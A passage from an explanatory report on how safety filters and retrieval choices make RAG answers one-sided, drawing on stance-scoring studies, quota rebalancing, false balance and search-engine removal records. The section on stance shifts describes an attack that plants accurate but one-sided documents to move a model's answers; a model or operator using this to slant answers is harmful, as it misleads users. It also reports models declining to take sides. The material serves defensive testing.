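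The notice appears to work well on these 200 questions, but they are the ones where it can help most. Suppose the operator also tests 200 questions that lost a document but can still be answered from the rest, and the model gets 170 right with the filtered context and 150 with the marked one, because the notice makes it abstain unnecessarily.

Which effect matters more depends on how common each situation is. If the filter removes the deciding document for 50 of every 1,000 questions where it removes anything, the notice prevents about 11 wrong answers but also about 97 correct ones. An operator answering questions about drug doses might accept that, but most others would want a notice that appears only when the missing document is likely to matter.

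## Testing balance on contested questions

A single document rarely settles a contested question. If a user asks whether schools should require uniforms, the search may find several good documents on each side. If a filter removes most of the documents on one side, the model can still write a fluent answer with accurate citations, so a test for missing answers won't detect the problem. The operator has to measure which side the answer takes and whether the filter changed which side that was.

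### Scoring the stance of an answer

The stance score works for answers as well as documents. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, had a separate language model classify each answer $a_q$ as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (-1), then averaged over a set of questions $Q$:

$$s = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} v(a_q), \qquad v \in \{+1, 0, -1\}.$$

This team is different from the one behind ShieldRAG. A score of +0.3 means supporting answers outnumber opposing ones by 30 per 100 questions. The classifier matched the reference labels on 45 of 50 answers, and one of the researchers had reviewed those labels.

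Yang and colleagues left refusals and blocked answers out of the score and reported them separately. Scoring a refusal as 0 makes a system look more balanced than it is. For example, if 100 answers all support a claim, the score is +1. If the model then refuses 50 of the questions and supports the claim in the other 50, counting refusals as 0 would lower the score to +0.5, even though every answer it gave still supports the claim.

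The average can stay at zero while a filter pushes 50 answers one way and 50 the other, so an operator should also count how many answers changed. The average also depends on how questions are worded, since "yes" means opposite things for "Is this drug safe?" and "Is this drug dangerous?" To detect a consistent lean, the operator has to code every question in the same direction, for instance by whether the answer agrees with official guidance.

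The test also needs a control, because even removing documents at random changes some answers. An operator could run 200 contested questions three times: with every retrieved document, with the filtered set, and with as many documents removed at random as the filter removed.

| | All documents | Filtered | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 80 | 62 | 79 |
| Neutral | 50 | 44 | 48 |
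| Opposing | 70 | 94 | 73 |
| Stance score | +0.05 | -0.16 | +0.03 |
| Answers that changed | | 58 | 41 |

Random removal changed 41 answers, but in both directions, so the score hardly changed. The filter changed 58 answers, mostly towards opposing. An operator who compared only these counts might conclude that the filter did little worse than random removal.

### Why citation checks miss one-sided answers

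Many automatic evaluations of RAG systems measure faithfulness, which is whether the sources support the claims in the answer. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) counts a claim as supported if a model assigns a probability of at least 0.5 that the cited source entails it. The paper notes that a system can therefore score well while citing the wrong sources. If all five documents that pass the safety filter oppose school uniforms, an answer that summarises them accurately gets a perfect faithfulness score.

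Some checks ignore omissions on purpose. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* includes the instructions for a faithfulness judge that its developers use in production on medical notes. The judge is instructed not to flag information that appears in the transcript but not in the note. This rule is sensible for summaries, which have to leave things out, but a judge that follows it will pass an answer that omits one side of a contested question.

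*eTracer* (2026) describes a citation display that highlights supporting sentences in green and contradicting ones in red. A reader could use it to notice when a model's answer leaves out contrary evidence from its sources. The display would not show evidence that the safety filter had removed, because that evidence never reached the model.

One-sided answers are common in deployed products, but filters aren't necessarily the reason. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited "deep research" systems, which run many searches and write a long report, and found one-sided responses to 54.7% of debate questions for GPT-5's version, 63.1% for YouChat's and 94.8% for Copilot's. The model itself can cause this. In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), 19 of 21 participants said the answers lacked a rounded view, and the answer engines often followed the bias in a question even when the retrieved sources offered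 other perspectives. Search tools can also contribute by returning documents that lean towards the political identity a query signals, according to *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026). On queries from Reddit, five of six tools showed this lean before any relevance filtering.

An operator who scores only the final answers can't tell these causes apart. Comparing answers from the full and filtered contexts, as in the test for missing answers, shows how much of the problem comes from the filter.

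### How far arguments move a model

How much a one-sided set of documents matters depends on how readily the model follows its sources. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, measured this on 107 contested issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, which publishes arguments for and against each one. They asked neutrally worded questions and varied the arguments in the prompt:

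- no arguments;
- arguments for one side only;
- three arguments for one side and one for the other;
- equal numbers for both sides.

Triedman and Shmatikov had nine models choose between position A and position B on each issue. They used six wordings, swapped the order of the positions and ran each prompt 15 times. They tested five of the models on all 107 issues. To save money, they tested the other four only on ten issues where the first five disagreed strongly.

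All nine models generally moved towards the side with more arguments. When asked about taking down historic statues, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split if it was given no arguments. It supported removal every time when all the arguments were in favour, and opposed it 97.2% of the time when all were against. The effect was weaker with 3:1 mixtures. The model supported removal 93.3% of the time when most arguments were in favour, and opposed it 59.4% of the time when most were against.

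Comparing a 3:1 mixture with a one-sided set is the closest this benchmark comes to testing a filter that removes the last dissenting document. Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, every time it was given only arguments against it, but 6.7% of the time when Triedman and Shmatikov added one argument in favour. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single contrary argument moved their stance by more than 50 percentage points. These are extreme cases picked from many, so the shift on a typical issue would be smaller.

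The models' stances on some issues hardly moved. In 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue (38.6%), the model chose the same side at least 95% of the time before seeing any arguments. All five models that ran the full benchmark did this on 21 issues, including school book bans and whether golf is a sport. Like famous facts, such issues can make a filter look harmless. Many of the test questions should therefore be ones that get divided answers without documents.

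In a few cases, answers shifted away from the position the documents argued for. One-sided arguments against banning TikTok, for example, made Llama 3.1 8B 12.2% more favourable to a ban. An operator therefore can't assume that removing opposing documents will always make an answer more supportive.

Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a side when the prompt contained no arguments. It refused 83.3% of the time on gun control, and more than 30% of the time on 19 issues. The refusals disappeared when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones. If a filter removes every document on gun control, a model like this might therefore decline to take a position. If the filter leaves two documents from the same side, the model may adopt that side, and the user couldn't tell from the answer that it would otherwise have declined.

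Real assistants can describe a disagreement instead of picking A or B, so the forced choice probably exaggerates how one-sided their answers would be. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, but Yang and colleagues found that a group of 2026 models still followed their documents.

### Unequal counts and repeated documents

A filter can make an answer worse by removing only some of the documents. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built a dataset called RAMDocs from ambiguous questions with more than one correct answer. For example, the answer to "When was Michael Jordan born?" is 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the computer science professor. A response counted as correct only if it included every valid answer and no false ones.

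For 200 questions with two valid answers, Wang and colleagues supplied one accurate document supporting one answer and between one and three supporting the other. When Llama 3.3 70B received all the documents in an ordinary prompt, its performance fell by up to 8% as the counts became more unequal. The researchers attribute this to a tendency to favour the answer with more sources and drop the other, so the professor's birth year can be missing from the answer even though the prompt includes the document that states it.

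Adding one to three false documents did far more damage, cutting performance by 46% with the same ordinary prompt. A filter that could remove that misinformation would probably be worth using on questions like these, even if it caused some imbalance between accurate documents.

The number of documents is also a poor measure of how much evidence the model has. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models documents that contradicted their initial yes-or-no answers. The documents were distinct in one condition and paraphrases of a single document in the other. The table shows how often the models changed their answers when given up to ten documents.

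| Model | Distinct documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Ten paraphrases of one argument changed more answers than ten separate arguments, but repetition had this advantage only in longer lists. When Llama changed its answer, it did so after an average of 1.27 distinct documents or 1.67 paraphrases. Repetition also had less effect when the model already had a document from each side. In that case, Llama responded more to distinct evidence, although some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases.

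A filter that removes nine of ten copies of a press release may make the answer better reflect the independent evidence, even though it greatly reduces the number of supporting documents. The operator should therefore group near-copies before comparing the two sides. However, removing copies on only one side can create a bias even if the distinct arguments on both sides survive.

Naphade also removed documents one at a time to find which had the most influence on the answer, then asked Llama to name that document. Llama was right on 26% of 200 questions, compared with roughly 11% expected from guessing among about nine documents per question. Deleting a source and rerunning the question is therefore a more reliable test of its influence than asking the model.

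### Stance shifts from accurate documents

Yang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could change a system's stance without adding anything false. For 210 contested questions on 42 topics, they added documents that argued for one side. A language model wrote these documents from real sources. Human reviewers checked a sample of 252 and judged that the sources supported every claim. A fact-checking filter should therefore let them through.

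The share of added documents among the for-and-against material on each topic averaged between 6.4% and 18.9%. The retriever passed its top five documents to Claude Opus 4.8, which had to answer from them. The stance scores moved further as the share grew:

| Added share | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | -0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | -0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | -0.234 |
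| 18.9% | +0.373 | -0.325 |

Without added documents, the score was +0.043. The added documents made up a larger share of the model's input than of the collection, which helps explain why such small shares produced large shifts. At the highest share, an average of 1.74 of the five documents in the prompt (about 35%) were added supporting documents. An operator should measure balance in the documents that reach the model, because a small imbalance in the collection can become a large one after ranking.

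Models other than Claude showed the same result. Yang and colleagues ran a separate test at the 18.9% share with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, Kimi K2.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Scores ranged from +0.318 to +0.495 with supporting documents added, and from -0.095 to -0.424 with opposing ones. Opposing documents affected Gemma the least.

The prompt probably contributed. It told the models to use only the supplied documents, to answer in three to five sentences, and not to say that the documents were insufficient. An assistant that could warn the user about one-sided sources might do better.

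### Restoring balance with a quota

Yang and colleagues tried to correct the shift by changing which five documents reached the model. A small classifier labeled the stance of the top 20 search results. The system then picked the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and the highest-ranked neutral one. If it couldn't find enough of one kind, it searched as far down as rank 50. If there still weren't enough, it filled the remaining places by rank, regardless of stance.

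They tested this quota with and without an instruction that warned the model about unbalanced documents and told it to weigh the best evidence on each side. These are the scores at the 18.9% share:

| Method | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| No change | +0.373 | -0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | -0.291 |
| Quota only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Quota and instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

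The quota accounted for most of the effect, as one would expect, since an instruction to weigh both sides can't supply a missing argument. With the quota and instruction together, the four other models also ended within about 0.06 of zero. On the original collection, the combination raised a rating of how well answers covered the arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 and barely changed the ratings for accuracy and source support.

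Reducing the number of slanted documents was not enough to ensure balance. When Yang and colleagues added opposing documents, maximal marginal relevance, a common method that picks documents that differ from one another in content, let through fewer of them than the quota did (0.90 per question against 0.99). Yet its stance score was further from zero, at -0.148 compared with +0.038 for the quota without the instruction. A filter's operator could likewise overlook an imbalance by reporting how many planted pages the filter caught without checking what was left on the other side.

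The quota failed in 10 of 420 cases because the search found no neutral document, even among the top 50 results. All ten concerned either standardised testing or selling birth control without a prescription. In one of the birth control cases, the system filled the empty place with a third supporting document. The answer was supportive both before and after the correction.

A quota can also fail when the classifier mislabels a document. On a question about electronic voting machines, two documents defended the machines by attacking online voting. The classifier labelled both as opposing, apparently because of their negative language. The model therefore received four supporting documents, one neutral one and no opposing ones, although the labels showed two supporting and two opposing. At least one of the five chosen documents had the wrong label in 30.5% of questions with supporting documents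 added and 23.3% with opposing ones. An operator who uses a quota should therefore have people check some of the labels.

A safety filter makes the missing-document problem more likely. In these tests, the opposing documents were still somewhere in the search results, but if a filter has removed all of them, a quota can't be met. Another search for opposing documents may not find them either. According to *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026), an ordinary search model often barely responded to the word "disproving" in a request for evidence against a claim. Training made it respond strongly, but also made it somewhat worse at capturing what the claim was about.

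### When an agent does its own searching

An AI agent often chooses its own queries, opens some of the results and decides when to stop, so the order of results can determine which ones it reads as well as which it reads first.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on small fictional worlds, so the models could not answer from memory. One question asked who had directed an invented symposium. Three documents named the right person and two named the wrong one. The first results page always showed one right document, one wrong document and one unrelated document. Xiao and Yu changed only whether the right or the wrong document came first. Each model could make three tool calls, each to run a search or open a document.

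Putting the wrong document first made agents more likely to give the wrong answer. The effect was detectable in nine of the ten models, ranging from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5. For the tenth, Claude Fable 5, too many responses were missing to establish even the direction of the effect. When all five relevant documents were in the prompt instead, an order effect was detectable in only one model, Qwen3-Next, at 7.5 points. Naphade also found only a small order effect when documents were supplied together, with Llama 3.1 70B 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the document that agreed with it came first.

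The two conditions differ in more than whether the agents searched. When all the documents were in the prompt, agents saw the full text and didn't have to make tool calls, and the remaining documents were in a different order each time. Many agents also declined to choose between the two names. GLM-5 declined in 89% of its searches, which limited how much larger the effect could be.

Some models gave wrong answers because they never opened the right document. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 answered incorrectly in 43% of the 142 trials in which it didn't open the right document, and in none of the 58 in which it did. But MiniMax answered incorrectly 66% of the time even after opening the right document.

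A user's guess can steer the search as well. When the question included a wrong guess and a request to check it, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell by 43.5 points, and its searches turned up contrary evidence far less often. Xiao and Yu detected no loss of accuracy in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. (Telling an agent to look for contrary evidence helps some models and harms others, so an operator has to test that correction too.)

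When a filter removes or demotes the first search result, another document moves to the top. The agent may open that document, accept its answer and stop searching. A test that puts all the remaining documents in the prompt at once would miss this effect. To detect it, an operator can save a fixed collection of pages, have the agent search them with and without the filter, and record which documents the agent opens.

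### From added documents to removed ones

Naphade deleted documents one at a time, while the other experiments added documents, reordered them or chose different sets. The experiments show that models respond to the balance of documents, but none ran a real safety filter, so they don't show how much a particular filter will change that balance.

The surviving-share formula can be used to estimate roughly how much filtering would have the same effect as adding documents. Yang and colleagues' original collection had almost equal numbers of supporting and opposing documents. Adding supporting documents until the additions made up 6.4% of the total would turn an even split into about 53 to 47. A filter would produce the same split if it removed 12% of the opposing documents and none of the supporting ones. To match an added share of 18.9%, it would have to remove about 32% of the opposing documents.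 Several published filters remove legitimate documents at rates in this range, but the comparison applies only if all the removed documents are on one side.

Removal could do less harm than these figures imply. The added documents were short, uniformly one-sided and often ranked high enough to reach the model, whereas a filter may remove documents that are long, hedged or ranked too low for the model to have received them anyway.

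But removal can also do more harm, because it can leave one side with no documents. In the poisoning experiment, the original opposing documents stayed in the collection and often still reached the model. The health insurance example from *MILLSTONE* shows how much difference one remaining argument can make. An operator should therefore report separately on questions where the filter removed every document on one side.

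### When an even split is the wrong target

Both *MILLSTONE* and *Factual Yet One-Sided* were designed for questions with no agreed answer. When evidence has settled a question, an even split is an error. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite a clear consensus or evidence for one side. One example is a commentator who accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but says it is fine for others to keep questioning it. The guide attributes false balance to the habit of presenting both sides to be fair, which suits opinions but not checkable facts. It also cites research suggesting that repeating a false position can sway an audience even when a fact-check accompanies it.

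A quota can create this problem automatically. Suppose 95 sound documents reject a claim and five support it. A rule requiring two documents for, two against and one neutral raises the supporting share of what the model reads from 5% to 40%. For the herbal supplement that supposedly cures type 1 diabetes, the rule would require two sellers' pages to be set against the medical evidence. If the safety filter had correctly removed those pages, their absence would count as a shortage under the quota.

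Models may not need such encouragement to be even-handed. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with users who showed increasing scepticism about science, and none shifted towards false balance. Llama used nearly three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus. The test varied the users' attitudes, not the documents, so it doesn't show that the models would still avoid false balance if half their sources rejected the consensus.

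Defenders of equal balance can reasonably reply that the number of documents on each side doesn't measure the evidence either. The way a system searches can produce almost any ratio. Naphade searched for each question twice, once as a positive statement, such as "Vaccines cause autism", and once as its denial. The resulting dataset had 7,428 documents for "yes" and 7,630 for "no". These totals are close largely because Naphade searched for both statements and kept only questions with documents on each side, so they don't show which answers are right. Two language models rated 1,019 of the "yes" documents as strong but only 394 of the "no" documents, though Naphade considered these ratings too subjective to use in the experiments.

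The main attraction of a quota is that it doesn't require anyone to decide who is right. But if an operator exempts "settled" questions, someone has to decide which questions are settled, and that carries the same risk as a filter that removes whatever contradicts current guidance.

Still, that is a reason to keep the list short and review it, not to treat every question as open. Equal numbers make sense for disputes about values, such as whether schools should require uniforms. For factual questions, the quality and independence of the evidence should decide how much space each side gets. Many questions involve both kinds of dispute. Whether a school should require vaccination depends partly on how to weigh parental choice against public health, and partly on how safe the vaccine is. A system can present both positions on parental choice and public health without giving equal space to a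 discredited claim about vaccine safety.

The target score for a balance test should depend on whether the evidence settles the question. Yang and colleagues could aim for zero because they chose questions with respectable arguments on both sides. If the evidence clearly refutes a claim, the right score is close to -1, and a filter that moves the answer from -0.9 to 0 has made it worse. The operator should write down the expected stance for each question, and the evidence for it, before seeing the model's answers.

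## Reporting removals: the record of search engines

An operator can test a filter by comparing a model's answers with and without it. Users can't make this comparison, and outside researchers usually can't either, because they see only the answers produced with the filter on. Web filters and search engines have hidden pages since the late 1990s, so there is a long record of how outsiders worked out what was missing and which disclosures helped them.

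### What a stricter setting buys

In 2002 the medical journal JAMA published a test of seven blocking programs by Richardson, Resnick and colleagues. American schools and libraries were installing such software to keep children away from pornography. The researchers ran the kinds of searches a teenager might make, sorted the results into health information and pornography, and checked what each program blocked at different settings. These are the averages:

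| Setting | Health pages blocked | Pornography blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

Going from the intermediate setting to the strictest one blocked one more pornographic page in 100, but also 19 more health pages in 100. If 40 documents in a typical candidate pool of 1,000 were bad, roughly the share that Dong and colleagues found, the same change would catch less than half an additional bad document on average and remove 182 additional good ones. A modern classifier will have different rates, but an operator who plots them may well find a similar range of thresholds, where tightening the filter removes many more good documents and catches almost no more bad ones.

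Blocking rates also varied widely by subject. PBS (2002) reported that, at the intermediate setting, the programs blocked 20% to 27% of the results for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". That is at least four times the average for health pages.

Newspapers drew opposite conclusions from the study. In the headlines compared in Reason's *Different Filters*, The New York Times reported that filters block many useful sites, while The Washington Times reported that they leave health sites accessible. Both headlines were accurate, but for different filter settings. The Washington Times headline applied to the least restrictive setting, which only one of 20 school districts and library systems used, according to a survey described in InternetNews' *Study*.

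Filtering software has improved over twenty years, but the trade-off remains. *Parents' Survey* (Tutor, 2025) describes filters that still miss obscene material and block information on medical treatment, drugs and relationships. The paper was written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wants stronger protection for children online.

### Comparing two lists: SafeSearch

School blocking software typically showed an error page when it refused a request. SafeSearch, which Google launched in 2000 to keep sexually explicit pages out of results, removed the page and moved the next one up without marking the removal. A line at the top of the screen showed that SafeSearch was on, but not whether it had removed anything from that search.

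Edelman (2003), in *Empirical Analysis of Google SafeSearch*, identified removed pages by running about 2,500 searches with SafeSearch on and off. The two lists of results normally matched exactly, so if a page appeared only in the unfiltered list, SafeSearch had omitted it. Edelman listed 15,796 omitted addresses, concentrating on those that looked like mistakes, and estimated that SafeSearch was hiding at least tens of thousands of pages with no explicit content.

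The list included the Library of Congress's index of legislation, a NASA site and a chemistry class at Middlebury College. *Sites Omitted from Google SafeSearch*, Edelman's selection of highlights, adds a Girl Scouts page on climbing a rope, which normally ranked third for "rope climb". A few errors had an obvious cause, such as the book title *Hardcore Visual Basic*, but Edelman could find no reason for most of the omissions. A year later, Techdirt's *Google Gets Flak For Too Stringent Parent Filter* (2004) reported a complaint that SafeSearch was dropping any domain containing the letters "sex", including PartsExchange.

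How often a user would encounter a missing result depended on the subject and on how far down the list they read. At least one of the first ten results was missing in 54.2% of searches for national newspapers, 25.8% of searches for countries and 8.3% of searches for congressional committees. At least one of the first 100 was missing in more than 90% of searches in every group. The figures for the first ten are more relevant to a RAG system, because it typically passes only a handful of documents to the model.

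On sensitive subjects such as reproductive health, the omissions seemed "essentially random" to Edelman. SafeSearch left out six of the top ten results for "sexuality". It omitted the peer-reviewed Electronic Journal of Human Sexuality but still listed the Society for the Scientific Study of Sexuality.

SafeSearch also omitted pages that warned about a subject along with pages that promoted it. It removed Drug Free America and the White House's drug policy office as well as sites advocating drug use, and the helpline 1-800-Gambler as well as online casinos. It also omitted groups campaigning against pornography. A language model that retrieves pages through a similar filter could be asked about gambling addiction and not receive the helpline's page. SafeSearch even omitted a BBC report on Chinese censorship and some of Edelman's own earlier studies, which would have made it harder to use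 for research on filtering.

A Google representative, posting as "GoogleGuy", replied in *Report critical of adult filters*, a thread that Brett_Tabke (2003) started on the trade forum WebmasterWorld. GoogleGuy liked the study but pointed out that SafeSearch never returned a page whose content Google did not have. A site might have blocked search engines, for example, or its server might have been down. The Colorado Virtual Library blocked all crawlers (the programs that collect pages for search engines), yet Google could still rank it first for "Colorado library" from descriptions on other sites. Google could not tell whether the page was safe, so SafeSearch left it out. GoogleGuy thought this was fair because users had chosen to turn the filter on, and added that no filter can be 100% accurate.

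This explains some of the omissions but probably not most of them. Edelman found that 26.7% of the listed addresses were missing from Google's store of saved pages. Google had the content of the rest, more than 11,000 addresses.

The two problems need different repairs. The owner of a page that couldn't be checked can change the site's settings, but if a classifier checked the page and got it wrong, someone has to fix the classifier. A RAG filter that drops documents whenever its classifier times out has the same ambiguity, so its log should record "not checked" separately from "judged unsafe".

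Edelman chose his search terms ad hoc, and he counted omitted pages without counting the legitimate pages that stayed, so his study doesn't give a false-positive rate. Search Engine Watch's *Harvard Criticizes Google's Adult Content Filter* complained that he hadn't tested any other search engine and said little about how well SafeSearch blocked pornography. The article also defended such filters with the story of a teacher whose innocent search had brought up porn sites in front of a class.

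Still, Google responded to the study quickly. Its help pages had explained how to report an explicit page that SafeSearch missed, but not how to report a page hidden by mistake. By April 10, 2003, Google had added a procedure for reporting wrongly hidden pages. Few users could have made such a report, however, because they never saw what was missing. Complaints are therefore mostly about bad pages that got through, and an operator who adjusts a filter in response to them will tend to make it too strict. Edelman suggested telling users how many results SafeSearch had excluded and offering a link to the full list.

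### Data voids and warning banners

Google has also tried leaving the results in place and adding a warning. It does this for data voids, which are search queries with few or no good documents available. Voids often form around breaking news or phrases that only conspiracy theorists use. A safety filter can also create one if it removes the few good pages that a search finds.

Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, studied 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media, often to get others to look something up. They ran every query through Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. About 1% brought up a warning banner, but at least 98% of those banners were only notices that there were no good matches. The banner that warned of possibly unreliable results appeared for 301 queries in the first round, about one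 in 4,700, and for fewer in the second.

The banner also appeared inconsistently. The researchers repeated those 301 searches 73 times, about four and a half hours apart, and for 90 of them the banner came and went. *The Quiet Disappearance of Google's Low Quality Content Advisory Banners* (Williams, 2025) shows two results pages, captured within hours of each other, for "vril lizard", a mythical creature that supposedly controls politicians' minds. Only one of the pages has the banner. The banner never appeared when a query restricted the search to a particular site, even one notorious for false health claims. Someone could therefore steer people to such a site without triggering a warning by sharing a query of that kind.

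To estimate how many voids the banners missed, Robertson and colleagues trained a model to predict where Google would place the low-quality banner. Counting only predictions with at least 90% confidence, they found 58 times as many low-quality voids as banners in the first round and 29 times as many in the second.

These multiples are rough. The model was trained on Google's inconsistent banners, and its estimate fell from 1.16% of queries to 0.44% in five months, although the average quality of the sites in the results barely changed. A simpler method supports the general conclusion. It counts every results page whose sites have an average quality score of 0.5 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such pages appeared for 0.83% of queries in the first round, about 40 times the number of banners. But the two methods often identify different searches. The simpler one classified only 17.9% of the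 pages with Google's banner as low-quality voids.

In August 2024 the low-quality banner stopped appearing. Williams and colleagues tried several computers in different American states and could not produce one, and none appeared in the September round. Google had not announced a change. Robertson and colleagues think that Google either switched the banner off or made its threshold extremely strict, but outsiders can't tell which. Better search results don't seem to be the reason, because many of the queries that used to get the banner still returned the same sort of sites.

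Users who relied on the banner would have had no way of knowing that its absence no longer meant anything. The same could happen with notices in AI answers, so an operator who uses them should publish the rule that triggers them and the date of every change. Robertson and colleagues could keep checking the results after the banner vanished because Google had never removed the pages.

### Public records of removals

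The best-documented removals from search engines are the ones that somebody requested. Copyright owners send most of these requests, under laws such as the American Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), and the numbers are enormous. Google Search handled more than 5 billion in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*, and removed over 2.7 billion addresses, or about 54%. Another 35% or so were not in Google's index at all. Google put them on a blacklist so that they could never appear. For the first half of 2026, Microsoft reports requests covering 254,670,551 addresses on Bing, of which it accepted 99.71%. (The two companies' acceptance rates are not comparable, since Microsoft counts only requests that meet its requirements.)

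Totals like these show how much a company removes but not whether it was right to. To judge that, outsiders need individual cases, which they can find in Lumen, an archive at Harvard that grew out of a conversation between two legal scholars, Wendy Seltzer and Jonathan Zittrain. According to Harvard Law School, Zittrain worried that nobody could track the effects of takedown requests unless the requests ended up in court. Companies voluntarily send the archive copies of the notices they receive. Google says it does so for transparency and accountability. By mid-2025, the archive held about 43 million notices citing almost 10 billion web addresses, according to Bellingcat's *Lumen*, a guide for investigators.

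People who read individual notices have found removals that total counts would not reveal. Lumen describes a routine copyright notice from an OnlyFans performer that led to the removal of unrelated pages about science and the environment. Its staff also found signs of an automated campaign of fraudulent notices against articles about a Russian Olympian. In 2023, leaked documents showed that Eliminalia, a Spanish company, had worked for scammers and convicted criminals to hide information of public interest. If a RAG system has a "report this document" button, some people will probably use it against accurate pages. Keeping each report, with its sender and reason, makes such campaigns much easier to spot.

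Publishing a list of removed pages can do harm, because it can help readers find them. To limit this harm, Lumen masks personal details such as email addresses. According to its guide *Lumen Notice Information Basics*, it may also restrict the full addresses of pages on some sites, such as those known for hosting intimate images without consent, to affiliated researchers. A RAG operator could similarly publish the domain and the reason for each removal, but let only vetted auditors read planted instructions or dangerous recipes.

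European delisting is narrower. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people can ask a search engine to drop certain results from searches for their names. Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* explains that it must comply if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, among other grounds, and that it weighs this against the public interest. The page itself stays online, and since the right covers searches for a name, other searches can still find it. Most safety filters are blunter, because they judge a document once and remove it for every question. In the semaglutide example, a filter that worked like delisting could withhold a page on extreme doses from someone asking how to take a dangerous amount and still supply it to a nurse asking about the symptoms of an overdose. (The catch is that the filter then depends on guessing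 what the user wants.)

Fortune (2018) reported that by February 2018 Google had received 655,000 delisting requests covering almost 2.5 million links and had removed 43.4% of the links. Requests are still increasing in at least some countries. Polskie Radio reports nearly 24,200 from Poland in 2025, up from about 13,800 the year before, with about half approved. Google can't publish the requests without exposing the people who wanted privacy, so it publishes the number of web addresses it did and did not delist, along with anonymised examples of its decisions (*Updating our "right to be forgotten" Transparency Report*). An operator whose documents are confidential could still disclose similar counts and anonymised examples.

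All these records omit pages that a classifier drops on its own, because each entry exists only if somebody requested a removal. SafeSearch's mistakes would therefore never have shown up in Lumen. Only the operator's own log could record what a safety filter removes.

### Pages that never reach the search

Some documents are missing from AI search because their publishers have kept the crawlers out. A website can do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that may not visit, though compliance is voluntary. Filter logs will not show these pages because they were never in the candidate pool.

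Reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. News publishers also block AI crawlers more often than websites in general. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6% of the million most popular websites blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's main crawler. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that about 75% of the publishers it sampled had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point.

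Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 40% to 50% of the reputable sites, but fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites, blocked ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user asks a question. The formula for the surviving share gives a rough idea of the effect. If 10 of 100 relevant pages come from misinformation sites and the crawler obeys every block, the misinformation share rises from 10% to between 15% and 18% before any safety filter acts. This assumes that every page is equally likely to reach the model, which would not be true with a good ranking system.

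In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in real products. In December 2025 they ran 11,500 queries through ordinary Google Search, the AI Overviews that Google shows above its results, and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model with search switched on. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and Nature, although Google Search and AI Overviews each used every one of them for at least 20 queries. All 21 block Google-Extended, the crawler name that sites list to keep their pages out of Gemini's training and its cited sources.

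AI Overviews also cited blocking sites less often than ordinary search did, even after Grossman and colleagues allowed for site popularity and type. That is odd, because Google says the block doesn't affect AI Overviews' access to the pages. The study doesn't establish the cause, and sites that block may differ from others in ways it didn't measure.

The sources that took their place were somewhat less reliable. For questions about American politicians, 15.0% of Gemini's rated sources had medium or low credibility, compared with 11.4% for AI Overviews and 10.6% for ordinary search. The ratings covered only about half of the sources, and Gemini's search differs from Google's in other ways, so blocking may explain only part of the gap.

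Blocking crawlers doesn't always remove a page from a chatbot's answers. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) describes an experiment with purpose-built websites that the researchers later closed to crawlers or took offline. Of 18 chatbots, 12 kept returning the sites' content in both cases, perhaps because they had already indexed it. A chatbot that still has an original article might then never receive the publisher's correction, which could be worse than losing the page altogether.

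An operator can look for this kind of gap by putting a few hundred typical questions to an ordinary search engine and listing the sites that appear often there but never in the RAG system's results. Each site's robots.txt file will show whether the publisher is blocking crawlers. If the publisher isn't, the operator's own domain list or filter may be responsible.

### From a list of results to a single answer

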